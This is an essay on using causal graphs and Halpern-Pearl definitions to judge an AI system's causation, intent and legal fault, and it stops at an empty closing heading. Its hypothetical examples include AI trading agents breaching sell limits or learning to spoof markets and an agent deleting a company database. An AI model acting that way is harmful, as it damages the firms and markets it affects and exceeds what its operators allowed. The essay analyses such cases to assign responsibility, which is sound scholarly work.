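# Causal Graphs and Legal Fault: Judging What an AI System Caused, Intended and Brought About as a Side Effect

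## Causal models and the law's levels of fault

Criminal and civil law grade a harm by the mental state of the person who caused it. Killing on purpose is a graver wrong than killing by taking a foolish risk, and killing by pure accident may be no wrong at all. Since about 2015, researchers in computer science, psychology and law have tried to define these grades using mathematical models of cause and effect, precisely enough that an investigator could apply them to an artificial agent, meaning software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal.

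Such an agent may do harm while pursuing its goal. A trading program told only to make money may wreck the market for a small firm's shares, and a delivery robot hurrying to its next address may run into a pedestrian. Somebody then has to decide whether the agent's action caused the harm and, if it did, whether the agent aimed at the harm, predicted it or took a risk of it, or whether nobody could have foreseen it. Engineers tend to call the harm a "side effect" in all of these cases. Hal Ashton (2022), in *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, objected that AI researchers had left the phrase vague, and that using it tacitly lowers responsibility for a harm, because nobody intends a side effect. To address this, he combined the levels of fault in an American model statute with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what.

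### The four levels of the Model Penal Code

A crime ordinarily has two parts: an act, such as firing a gun and killing someone, and a mental element, which lawyers call mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2018) observe in *Decoding Guilty Minds* that jurors must therefore decide what a stranger was thinking months or years earlier. Prosecutors must prove the mental element separately for each ingredient of the offence, whether conduct, result or surrounding circumstance. For a circumstance, this could mean proving that the defendant knew a briefcase contained drugs. Harm by an AI system is mostly a matter of results, so the definitions for results matter most here.

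The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the most influential list of mental elements in 1962, in section 2.02 of its Model Penal Code. Under the text reprinted by Open Casebook, an online publisher of legal teaching materials, a person acts *purposely* towards a result if it is his "conscious object" to cause it. He acts *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it, and *recklessly* if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it. He acts *negligently* if he should be aware of such a risk but is not.

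*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of a hunter shooting at a bird to distinguish knowledge from recklessness. The hunter is reckless if he fires over a person's head at the bird and kills the person. He acts knowingly if he fires *through* the person to hit the bird, because the death is practically certain even though he does not want it. The example can be extended to the other two culpable states, purpose and negligence. The hunter acts purposely if he wants the person dead and aims at them. He is negligent if he fires into a hedge beside a busy footpath and it never occurs to him that someone might be walking behind it. If the victim was lying in undergrowth where no sensible person would have thought to look, the hunter is blameless, the term Ginther and colleagues use for a person with none of the four culpable states.

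The same death can be a different offence depending on the killer's level of fault. Under the Code a purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a reckless one is ordinarily manslaughter, and a negligent one is negligent homicide. Ginther and colleagues note that in many states the difference between the upper two levels and the lower two can mean decades in prison rather than probation.

Shen and colleagues describe the scheme as divided along two dimensions, desire and risk-taking. Only purpose depends on desire, so a gunman who wants to hit someone acts with purpose even if the shot is very unlikely to land. Knowledge and recklessness differ in how likely the actor thought the harm was. Recklessness and negligence involve the same kind of risk and differ in whether the actor noticed it. Proving purpose or knowledge therefore requires evidence about the actor's own mind, while proving negligence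 requires a comparison with a reasonable person. Recklessness requires some of each, since under the Code, ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

Proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a lower one, so where a statute requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is enough. Where a statute names no level, the Code requires at least recklessness. If nobody aimed at a harm, a court can therefore still ask whether a lower level of fault applies.

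The Code is a model and binds nobody by itself. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that section 2.02 is mainly a recommendation that legislatures replace old words of no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", with the four new terms. Antill (2022), in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, cites a 2007 count by which over two-thirds of US states had adopted the Code in whole or in part, though the federal criminal code still has no general definitions of this kind. In English law, "direct intent" corresponds to purpose, and "oblique intent", which means foreseeing a result as virtually certain without aiming at it, corresponds roughly to knowledge. Below these, English law also has recklessness and negligence.

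The ranking is popular but disputed. Antill points out that many philosophers and criminal-law theorists judge blame by what an act reveals about how much the actor values other people. By that measure, a callous risk-taker can be more blameworthy than someone who killed on purpose, and Antill argues that such reversals are common in homicide. A formal definition that copies the Code's order is open to the same dispute.

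### The plane bombing as a causal model

The Code's definitions often refer to causation. For example, an actor may aim to *cause* a result, or be aware that his conduct *will cause* it. To compute anything from these definitions, an investigator needs an explicit account of which events cause which. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes, plus outside variables that represent chance.

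Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, builds a causal model from a case in a 2015 report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A plane owner can either plant a bomb on their own plane to collect the insurance or go shopping. The owner does not want the people on board to die but knows that an explosion is virtually certain to kill them. Each variable in the model is 1 if the event it represents happens and 0 if it does not.

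| Variable | Equals 1 when | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| B | the owner decides to plant the bomb | none; the owner chooses |
| P | the bomb is on the plane | P = B |
| S | the owner goes shopping | S = not B |
| E | the plane explodes | E = P and U_E |
| I | the insurer pays | I = E and U_I |
| D | the passengers and crew die | D = E and U_D |

The three U's are the outside variables, which nothing else in the model affects. U_E equals 1 if the bomb would go off when planted, U_I equals 1 if the insurer would pay after an explosion, and U_D equals 1 if an explosion would kill everyone on board. They represent details of the detonator, the insurer's claims office and the cabin that the model leaves out, and each has its own probability of being 1.

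Unlike algebraic equations, these run in one direction only, from the right-hand side to the left. Putting the bomb on the plane can make the plane explode, but blowing the plane up by other means would not put a bomb on it. The causal graph shows these directions with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation includes it on the right-hand side, and it has no loops. One path runs from B to P to E and then forks, with one arrow to the payout I and another to the deaths D. A separate arrow runs from B to S. It will be important later that the deaths and the payout lie on different branches and neither causes the other.

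A *setting* is one full assignment of values to the outside variables. Together, the setting and the owner's choice determine everything else. If all three U's equal 1, planting the bomb (B = 1) gives P = 1, S = 0, E = 1, I = 1 and D = 1. If the owner goes shopping instead, S = 1 and the rest are 0. If the setting changes so that the bomb is a dud (U_E = 0), planting it gives P = 1 and nothing further happens.

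The three on-off outside variables have eight possible settings. Because the variables are independent, the probability of a setting is the product of the probabilities of its three values. If p_E, p_I and p_D are the probabilities that U_E, U_I and U_D equal 1, then the setting in which the bomb works, the insurer refuses to pay and the explosion is deadly has probability p_E × (1 − p_I) × p_D. The probability of a payout after planting the bomb is the sum over all settings in which U_E and U_I are both 1, or p_E × p_I. The model represents all uncertainty about how events will turn out as uncertainty about which setting is the real one.

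An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with that value and deleting the arrows into it. All the other equations stay the same. Ashton takes the operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If all three U's stay at 1, the owner plants the bomb, and an intervention forces E = 0, then the payout and the deaths both become 0 because they are downstream of E. The bomb is still on the plane, because P is upstream and the intervention does not change it. By contrast, an observer who knew about the bomb and *learned* that the plane had landed safely would conclude that the bomb was a dud. Forcing E = 0 does not support that conclusion, because E no longer depends on the bomb's quality.

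If we next force D = 0 and leave E alone, as if everyone on board had a parachute, the plane still explodes and the insurer still pays. The payout therefore depends on the explosion but not on the deaths. Formal definitions of intent rely heavily on contrasts of this kind. Some also use interventions to construct worlds that could never occur under the original equations, such as one in which the owner goes shopping and the insurance money arrives anyway.

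A *counterfactual* is a question about what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different, given what did happen. Suppose the owner planted the bomb, the plane exploded, everyone died and the insurer paid. Would everyone still have died if the owner had gone shopping? To answer this, we first infer the setting from the facts. The explosion means U_E = 1, the payout means U_I = 1, and the deaths mean U_D = 1. We then keep that setting, intervene to make B = 0, and run the equations again. P becomes 0, so E becomes 0, so D becomes 0, and everyone lives.

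The facts do not always determine the setting. If the bomb was a dud, we know from the record that U_E = 0, but we don't know U_I, because nobody filed a claim. We can then give only a probability, p_I, that the insurer would have paid if the bomb had worked.

### Adding choices, goals and beliefs

The model so far does not include what the owner wanted. An *influence model* adds this by giving two kinds of variable a special role. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices; here B is the only one. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, measure numerically how good or bad outcomes are for the agent. This example needs a utility node each for the payout, the shopping trip and the deaths, and the owner's total utility is the sum of the three.

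The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that assigns a choice to whatever the agent can observe beforehand. A self-driving car's policy might run from camera images to steering commands. The plane owner observes nothing first, so the policy is simply B = 1 or B = 0. Each option has an expected utility:

EU(b) = Σ Pr(u) × utility(b, u)

The sum runs over all eight settings u, and utility(b, u) is the owner's total utility in the world that results from choice b and setting u. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the larger sum. If the payout is large and the owner only mildly likes shopping, the owner plants the bomb. On Ashton's analysis, the owner then directly intends the payout but not the deaths. Ashton concedes that expected-utility maximisation is a strong assumption to make about anybody, since real actors may not be fully rational and an outsider may not know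 their utilities.

One earlier approach included the mental element of fault in a causal model as a given fact. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) models a case in which Anne spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it, using a variable that equals 1 if Anne was negligent. This lets us study how one person's fault affects the status of another's act as a cause, but someone must first decide whether Anne was negligent. An influence model might let us infer the mental element from the agent's options, goals and expectations.

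Expectations depend on whose model of the world is used. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) takes the graph to represent the agent's beliefs, a *subjective model*, because intention depends on what the agent believes. If the plane owner wrongly thought that the plane would fly empty under remote control, then no choice leads to deaths in the owner's subjective model, even if people in fact died. Ashton lists four factors that determine culpability for a side effect: intention, causation, whether the actor foresaw the harm, and whether a reasonable person would have. Causation depends on how the world actually works, intention and foresight on the agent's subjective model, and negligence on the model that a reasonable person would have held in the agent's place.

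An AI system is not a legal person, so no court can convict it, but the people around the system still have uses for the models. Some conduct is unlawful only because of its aim. US law, for instance, forbids "spoofing", which is placing an order on a market with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. To check before launch whether a trading program that learns its own strategy has learned to spoof, a bank needs a definition of intent that applies to programs. After a harm, a court may treat the system's aims as evidence about its owner, who may have known of them or deliberately avoided finding out. Engineers can seldom prove in advance that autonomous software will behave properly, so investigators have to examine it afterwards, as *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) argues. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives AI agents their own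 nodes in a graph of everyone involved. The agents cannot bear liability, but their characteristics help to determine how much legal weight to give the links from their designers and deployers. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a method for auditing groups of AI agents after something has gone wrong. It offers its causal findings to insurers, regulators and courts, and leaves them to apportion liability.

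## When an AI system's action counts as a cause

Before grading an AI system's fault for a harm, an investigator has to establish that the system's action was an *actual cause* of the harm, meaning an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. A system that did not cause the harm cannot be at fault for causing it, whatever it wanted or expected. Courts deal mostly with claims about actual causation, such as "Thirty years of smoking gave David cancer," rather than claims about general tendencies, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer."

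Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code uses this test, although a few jurisdictions claim to ask whether the act was sufficient for the harm (Robinson, 2015, *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*). In a structural causal model, the but-for test is the counterfactual calculation from the plane bombing. Everyone would have lived if the owner had gone shopping, so planting the bomb caused the deaths.

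### Two cases that defeat the but-for test

Suppose a bank forbids its software to sell more than 50,000 shares of a small firm in one day. Two trading agents, A and B, each sell 60,000. If agent A had sold nothing, agent B would still have breached the limit, and vice versa. Under the but-for test, neither sale caused the breach, so the breach would have no cause.

Now suppose a cleanup agent deletes a company's customer database. A migration agent has sent the same command, but it arrives a moment later, when there is nothing left to delete. The but-for test fails again, because the migration agent's command would have deleted the records even if the cleanup agent had done nothing. But here only the cleanup agent destroyed the database. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In their standard example, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also uses, Suzy and Billy throw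 rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

A better test should therefore implicate both trading agents but only one of the deleting agents.

### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. As Halpern restates it, an event causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of events that all happened and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that event.

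By this test, both trading agents' sales are causes. Agent A's sale was sufficient for a breach by itself, and if we remove it from the set, nothing is left to produce one. The same is true of Agent B's sale.

The database is a harder case because the cleanup agent's command passes the test, but the migration agent's command also looks sufficient for the database to be gone. Wright considered a similar case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. He said the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had still been alive when it took effect, and she was not. By the same reasoning, the migration agent's command would be a cause only if the database had still existed when the command arrived.

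Halpern objects that this extra condition does not make the set any more sufficient. If Pamela drinks the poisoned tea, she ends up dead whether or not she is alive when the poison acts. He adds that it is hard to know where to stop listing conditions, since the poison also kills Pamela only if she has no immunity to it and nobody has given her an antidote. The NESS test has no definition of "sufficient" that would settle such questions. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) uses structural equations to state a definition in the spirit of the test, and proves that it agrees with the then-current Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet. The weakness of the NESS test thus seems to lie more in its wording than in the idea behind it.

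### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In the modified form, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome O, in a given model and setting, if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and O both happened.
2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that O would not have happened if we had set X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value.
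3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is [X ← x′, W ← w] not-O, where w stands for the actual values of the variables in W. If W is empty, this is the but-for test, so any single event that passes it is also a cause under this definition. The third condition is necessary because X can be several variables. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

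To apply the definition to the database, let C and M equal 1 if the cleanup agent and the migration agent send their commands. Let C_hit and M_hit equal 1 if the command in question actually removes the database, and let G equal 1 if the database is gone. The equations are:

- C_hit = C
- M_hit = M and not C_hit
- G = C_hit or M_hit

Both agents sent the command, but the cleanup agent's command removed the database (C_hit = 1) and the migration agent's did not (M_hit = 0). To test whether the cleanup agent's command was a cause, we hold M_hit at 0 and set C to 0. Neither command then removes the database, so G = 0 and the cleanup agent's command is a cause. If we instead set M to 0, the cleanup agent still removes the database, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so the migration agent's command is not a cause.

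This works only because the model includes M_hit. If its only equation were G = C or M, it would treat the two agents alike. Halpern concludes more generally that when one cause preempts another, a model can identify the real cause only if it includes a variable that would have had a different value if the rival had been the cause. He compares such a variable to evidence in court about which side of the body a bullet entered. For the deleted database, the evidence might be a log entry showing that the migration agent's command found nothing.

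The equation for the breach of the trading limit is L = A or B, where A is 1 if agent A sells and B is 1 if agent B sells. If we set only A to 0, the breach still occurs, because B is actually 1 and the definition does not allow us to change it when testing A alone. Agent A's sale is therefore not a cause by itself, and neither is agent B's. Setting both to 0 prevents the breach, so the two sales *together* are the cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

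| | Each trading agent's sale | Cleanup agent's command | Migration agent's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS test | a cause | a cause | depends on the meaning of "sufficient" |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | a cause | a cause | not a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | part of a joint cause | a cause | not a cause |

The older versions make each sale a cause because they let us imagine that the other agent did not sell. Allowing such imagined changes gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose one man loads a gun for a second man, who never fires it, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because we can imagine that the second man fired and the third did not. The 2005 version fixed this case, but critics found other counterexamples. The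 modified version avoids many of them by letting us hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had.

The difference between a cause and part of a cause seems to matter little in law, provided that a court accepts either. Halpern observes that parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. The modified version also distinguishes two situations that the older versions treat alike. If each agent had sold 30,000 shares, both sales would have been necessary for the breach, and each would be a cause rather than part of one.

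Any version of the definition may be slow to apply to a large system. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large model. The difficulty comes from the number of possible sets W to try.

### Degrees of responsibility

Each voter for the winner of a landslide helped cause the victory, but no single voter mattered much. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a degree of responsibility that measures how much each one mattered. The degree is 0 for an action that was not a cause of the outcome and 1/(k + 1) for an action that was, where k is the least number of changes to other variables that would make the action decisive.

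If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to switch, making the count 6–5, before any one of the remaining supporters could change the result. So k = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. After a 1001–0 win, it is 1/501. The degrees in the 6–5 election add up to 6, so they are not shares of a fixed total, and a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

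For the trading agents, k = 1 because only one change is needed: if agent B had not sold, agent A's sale would have decided whether the bank breached its limit. Each agent's degree is therefore 1/2. If each had sold 30,000 shares and the breach had required both sales, each would have degree 1. The formula was designed for the older Halpern-Pearl definition, under which each sale is a cause. Under the modified definition, both agents will score 0 unless the formula is also applied to parts of causes.

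In the database example, the migration agent scores 0 because its command was not a cause. The cleanup agent's score depends on which imagined situations we allow. If we may suppose that the migration agent sent its command but it failed, no further change is needed and the cleanup agent scores 1. If that seems too far-fetched, we have to suppose that the migration agent never sent its command. That counts as one change, so the cleanup agent scores 1/2. Halpern works through the same choice for Suzy and Billy.

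Halpern also admits that the formula is naive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and can split them, another controls 3, and both back the winner. The smaller voter gets a degree of 1/2, because a single change, in which the larger voter splits 4–4, makes the 3 votes decisive. The smaller voter would still get 1/2 with only one vote if the larger voter had a thousand. Halpern suggests several alternatives, such as weighting the variables or counting how many of the possible changes make an action decisive. By that count, three of the larger voter's eight possible changes make the smaller voter decisive, for a degree of 3/8. The owner of a trading agent that sold a few shares alongside a much larger seller would have good reason to prefer one of these alternatives.

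### Agents that respond to one another

So far the agents have acted independently, but AI agents that work together often react to one another's actions. Suppose the migration agent checks first and sends its delete command only if the cleanup agent has not. The but-for test still fails, because the migration agent would have sent its command if the cleanup agent hadn't. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, we hold fixed the fact that the migration agent sent no command, and the cleanup agent's command is then the cause.

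Holding a later agent's behaviour fixed can also give strange results. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Most people find this odd, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. Similarly, if one software agent patches a server and another runs a dangerous test only on patched servers, the patch counts as a cause of the server's survival, even though the second agent would not have run the test without it.

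Halpern and Hitchcock deal with such cases in *Graded Causation and Defaults* by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. A world in which X is changed and the outcome does not occur counts as evidence that X caused the outcome only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. A world where the assassin poisons the coffee without an antidote is less normal than the actual one, because it requires an assassin who intends to kill, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what morality, law, company policy or the proper functioning of a machine requires.

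### Remote harms and intervening acts

The law does not hold people responsible for everything they cause. In Robinson's example, a gunman shoots at a victim and misses. The victim runs away and, twenty blocks later, a piano that workers are hoisting falls and kills him. He would not have been there but for the shot, yet everyone agrees that the gunman is guilty of attempted murder, not murder. Lawyers say that the shot was not the *proximate cause* of the death. If a delivery robot makes a pedestrian miss her bus and the bus she takes instead crashes, the robot is likewise only a but-for cause of her injuries.

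Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant is not liable for a result that was "too remote or accidental" for liability to be just. Robinson likes this wording but thinks the drafters were wrong to put it in the test of the defendant's state of mind, where the jury has to compare the actual result with the one the defendant had in mind. A gunman who aims at the heart but hits a lung, so that the victim drowns in his own blood, should obviously be guilty of murder, but under the Code the jury first has to decide whether this was the "same kind" of harm as the one he planned. Robinson would make remoteness a requirement on the link between conduct and result, alongside the but-for test. He believes the drafters' mistake is one reason most states rejected the provision.

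Robinson's version would also be easier to apply to software. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that some learning programs choose actions without explicitly predicting the results. Such a program may contain no planned manner of harm to compare with the actual one, but an investigator can still ask how freakish the chain of events was.

Normality gives one way to model remoteness. *Graded Causation and Defaults* discusses a chain in which a lit match ignites a cask of rum, the fire destroys a ship, the insurer suffers a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The match could lead to the suicide only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy with that insurer, and a mentally unstable executive. The insurer's loss could lead to the suicide with only the last of these unusual conditions.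 Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking therefore places the loss above the match as a cause of the suicide. A long chain of routine steps would not weaken the link in this way. Because this is only a ranking, a court must still decide how weak a link can be and still count as a cause.

A second limit is that another person's later act, if free and deliberate, traditionally breaks the chain of causation between an earlier act and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then the highest court for English criminal appeals, quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because an informed adult had freely chosen to inject the drug.

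Ashton leaves intervening acts out of his account because he finds them hard to put in a causal framework. The plane bombing shows part of the difficulty. A structural causal model treats a person's choice as a variable like any other, so an outcome can depend on an earlier act through that choice just as it can through a detonator. If the supplier had not handed over the syringe, the other man would not have injected that dose, and the model's equations don't represent the fact that he injected it freely.

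Halpern and Hitchcock try to add what is missing by ranking how abnormal each person's conduct is. In one case, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob's cigarette ignites it. Under the traditional doctrine, Anne is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he was malicious. The equations cannot explain this difference, because the fire depends on both people in either case. Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as less abnormal than Anne's negligence, and his malice as more abnormal. Anne's negligence is therefore the stronger cause if Bob was careless, and Bob's malice is the stronger cause if he was malicious. This only partly matches the doctrine, because Anne remains a cause even when Bob is malicious. It also requires the investigator to know Bob's mental state before deciding what Anne caused.

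Under the rule in *Kennedy*, a free, informed human decision can break the chain between someone else's conduct and a harm. An AI agent's choice does not meet that test, because present law does not treat software as a person capable of such a decision. Ashton notes that an owner who intends an algorithm to do something criminal is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. The law treats people who use an unwitting human as their instrument the same way. On this view, an agent's decision to sell shares does not break the chain, just as a timer setting off a bomb does not.

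The answer is less clear when the owner did not want the harm. The traditional doctrine also lets a very improbable event break the chain, so an owner might argue that the agent's behaviour was as improbable as the falling piano. This argument would not require the agent to have free will. It should be weaker if the owner knew that the agent learned its own strategies and might do something unexpected. Courts would also have a practical reason to resist a broader rule under which a machine's choice relieved its owner of responsibility. When Bob's malice relieves Anne, Bob can still be held responsible for the fire, but if a machine's choice relieved its owner, there might be nobody to hold responsible, which is the "responsibility gap" that Ashton describes.

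### Whether the verdict depends on the modeller

All of these verdicts depend on the variables in the model. Suppose a hundred engineers could have revoked the cleanup agent's access to the database, but only one was on duty. All hundred failures to act are causes of the deletion if the model has a variable for each engineer, and none are if it has no such variables. Halpern makes the same point with a hundred doctors who do not treat a patient, only one of whom was assigned to that patient. Normality helps distinguish the assigned doctor from the rest, because it is normal for doctors to treat their own patients and abnormal for them to treat someone else's.

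A more worrying example changes the verdict on the trading agents without changing when the limit is breached. Let ONLY_B equal 1 if agent B sells and agent A does not, and rewrite the equation as L = A or ONLY_B. Both agents sold, so ONLY_B was 0. If we hold it at 0 and set A to 0, there is no breach, so agent A's sale is now a cause by itself, and agent B's sale is no longer part of any cause. Halpern constructs the same model for a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, and regards the result as an advantage. He argues that someone who builds the model this way cares only whether the fire was due to the lightning.

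That reply is less reassuring in court, where agent B's owner would benefit from such a model. But ONLY_B faces an objection that M_hit in the database case does not. A delete command can fail for its own reasons, such as a lost connection, so it makes sense to hold M_hit at 0 while changing the cleanup agent's behaviour. ONLY_B is just a combination of A and B, so it cannot equal 0 if agent B sells and agent A does not. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that some choices of variables give no well-defined equations, and that this counts against using those variables.

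Choosing better variables does not settle every case. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older versions, the smaller polluter's status depends on whether the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern says that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause, but concedes that the right answer is unclear.

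Ranking worlds by normality gives the modeller still more freedom. Halpern acknowledges that a suitable ranking can make any claim of causation come out false. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) raises a related objection, based on Wright's division of a civil case into three stages. The court first identifies wrongful conduct, then asks whether that conduct contributed to the harm, and then considers whether other causes reduce or remove the defendant's responsibility. The second stage is supposed to be purely factual, but according to the paper, the Halpern-Pearl approach handles the difficult cases only by giving up that requirement.

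Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the causal structure is objective, since once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, there is a fact about which equations are correct. They argue that actual causation is a more specialised idea, which people use after the event to assign responsibility, and that norms properly play a part in it. Lawyers can also argue rationally about which norms apply. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, a court could treat it as a cause of the death, but if it met the standard, the court would blame the circumstances of the accident.

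The reply is convincing about how people ordinarily talk about causes, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to grade fault. If an action counts as a cause partly because it was wrongful, and the court then asks separately how wrongful it was, the same wrong counts twice. Wright's stages suggest that a court could avoid this by applying the modified definition without ranking worlds and considering norms only when deciding whether the harm was too remote. The drawback is that the bodyguard's antidote would again count as a cause of the victim's survival.

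## Which outcomes the system directly intended

Once an investigator has shown that a system's action caused a harm, the most serious possibility to check is direct intent, meaning that the system acted to bring about the harm, either as an end or as a means. English judges avoid defining intent for juries. In *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge advised judges to leave the question to the jury's "good sense". A bank checking its trading program for spoofing has no jury, so it needs a definition of intent.

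### What a definition has to get right

Ashton worked through criminal cases and textbooks to find out what a definition of intent for algorithms would have to respect. His 2021 draft lists twelve requirements. *The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, lists seven from the version published in 2022:

1. The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result. A driver whose tyre flicks a stone through a shop window did not intend the damage.
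2. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.
3. The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresaw. A man who brought cannabis into the UK thinking it was currency was not guilty of attempting to import a prohibited substance, because importing currency was legal, although he believed otherwise.
4. Intent does not depend on success. Someone who tries to set off a bomb, not knowing that undercover police sold him fake explosives, still intends an explosion.
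5. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. A man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption intended to corrupt a public official.
6. Side effects can count as intended in a weaker sense. The plane owner cannot escape a murder charge by saying that he only wanted the insurance money.
7. Results of future actions count only if the agent has committed itself to those actions. Two hunters who agree that one will shoot whatever leaves the bushes, even if it is plainly a person, have gone beyond imagining a killing.

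The sixth requirement concerns oblique intent, so a definition of direct intent should exclude side effects. Ashton also suggests that software running a fixed policy arguably meets the seventh requirement, because it is already committed to following that policy.

Under Ashton's own definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action might cause the result, and aimed at the result. The last condition is the difficult one. Ashton allows the aim to be explicit or implicit, and an implicit aim exists whenever the agent had another option that was less likely to cause the result. He argues that courts already judge aims this way because they cannot look inside a defendant's head. For example, a person who knowingly points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires can hardly deny aiming to harm them.

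The implicit aim definition, however, makes the deaths in the plane bombing directly intended, because the bomber could have gone shopping instead, which was less likely to kill anyone. The same reasoning would make almost any foreseen side effect intended. A definition has to identify the agent's *reasons* for acting to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

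One way to find an agent's reasons is to ask what it would do if it were going to get the outcome anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow without her help, so she waters them in order to make them grow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turn this idea into a calculation in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*.

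Suppose the agent took action a and could have taken a *reference action* a′ instead. Choose a set Y of variables. In every setting, force the variables in Y to the values they would have had under a, and then calculate the expected utility of a′. The agent intends to affect the variables in Y if two conditions hold:

1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, Y ← Y_a), where Y_a stands for the values that Y would have had under a.
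2. No smaller set, made by removing variables from Y, meets the first condition.

If there are several reference actions, the calculation uses the one with the highest expected utility. An agent intends to affect a single variable if that variable belongs to at least one such set.

For the plane owner, Ashton assigns a utility of 100 to the payout, 1 to the shopping trip and some negative number to the deaths. Let that number be −50, and suppose that the bomb works, the insurer pays and an explosion kills everyone. Planting the bomb then gives 100 − 50 = 50. The only alternative is to go shopping, and its utility depends on what we guarantee:

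| What we guarantee | Utility of going shopping | At least 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | no |
| The payout | 100 + 1 = 101 | yes |
| The explosion | 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 | yes |
| The deaths | −50 + 1 = −49 | no |
| The payout and the deaths | 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 | yes |

Guaranteeing the explosion also produces the payout and the deaths, because the explosion causes both. The owner therefore intends the payout as an end and the explosion as a means. The bomb's presence on the plane is also a means, by the same calculation.

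The deaths alone fail the first condition. The payout and the deaths together meet it, but they fail the second condition because the payout is enough by itself. No other combination makes the deaths necessary, so the owner does not directly intend them.

This result depends on the exact wording of the second condition. Ashton's restatement of the definition compares Y only with smaller sets that still contain the outcome being tested. To test the deaths, we would then compare "payout and deaths" with "deaths" but not with "payout". Since the deaths alone give only −49, the pair would count as minimal, and the owner would directly intend the deaths. The 2018 definition compares Y with *every* smaller set, including "payout", so the pair is not minimal. Ashton's conclusion that the owner does not directly intend the deaths is therefore correct under the 2018 definition, but does not follow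 from his restatement.

So far the definition identifies which variables the agent meant to affect, but not which values it meant them to take. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with lung cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor meant to affect whether the patient lived. To avoid concluding that the doctor intended the death, they add that an agent intends a value only if its action could have produced that value and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. Under this condition, the doctor intended to cure the patient.

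### Blocking the outcome

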